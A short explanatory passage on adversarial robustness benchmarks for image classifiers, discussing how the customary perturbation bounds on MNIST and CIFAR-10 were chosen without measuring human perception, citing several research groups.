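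According to Croce and colleagues, researchers chose the standard bounds so that the correct label should stay the same, which is a weaker requirement than people not noticing the change. On MNIST the usual ℓ∞ bound is 0.3, or 76 grey levels. Carlini and colleagues write that people can often still read a digit under noise of that size, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The distance between images of different digits also limits how large a useful bound can be. Half of all MNIST digits lie within an ℓ2 distance of 9 of an image of a different digit, so a bound of that size lets an attacker turn any of them into another digit.

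Researchers made these judgements about pictures without measuring what viewers notice. Qin and colleagues tested their altered speech on listeners, but the image benchmarks use bounds that became customary. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the usual values, and they argue that a bound only makes sense in relation to the dataset.
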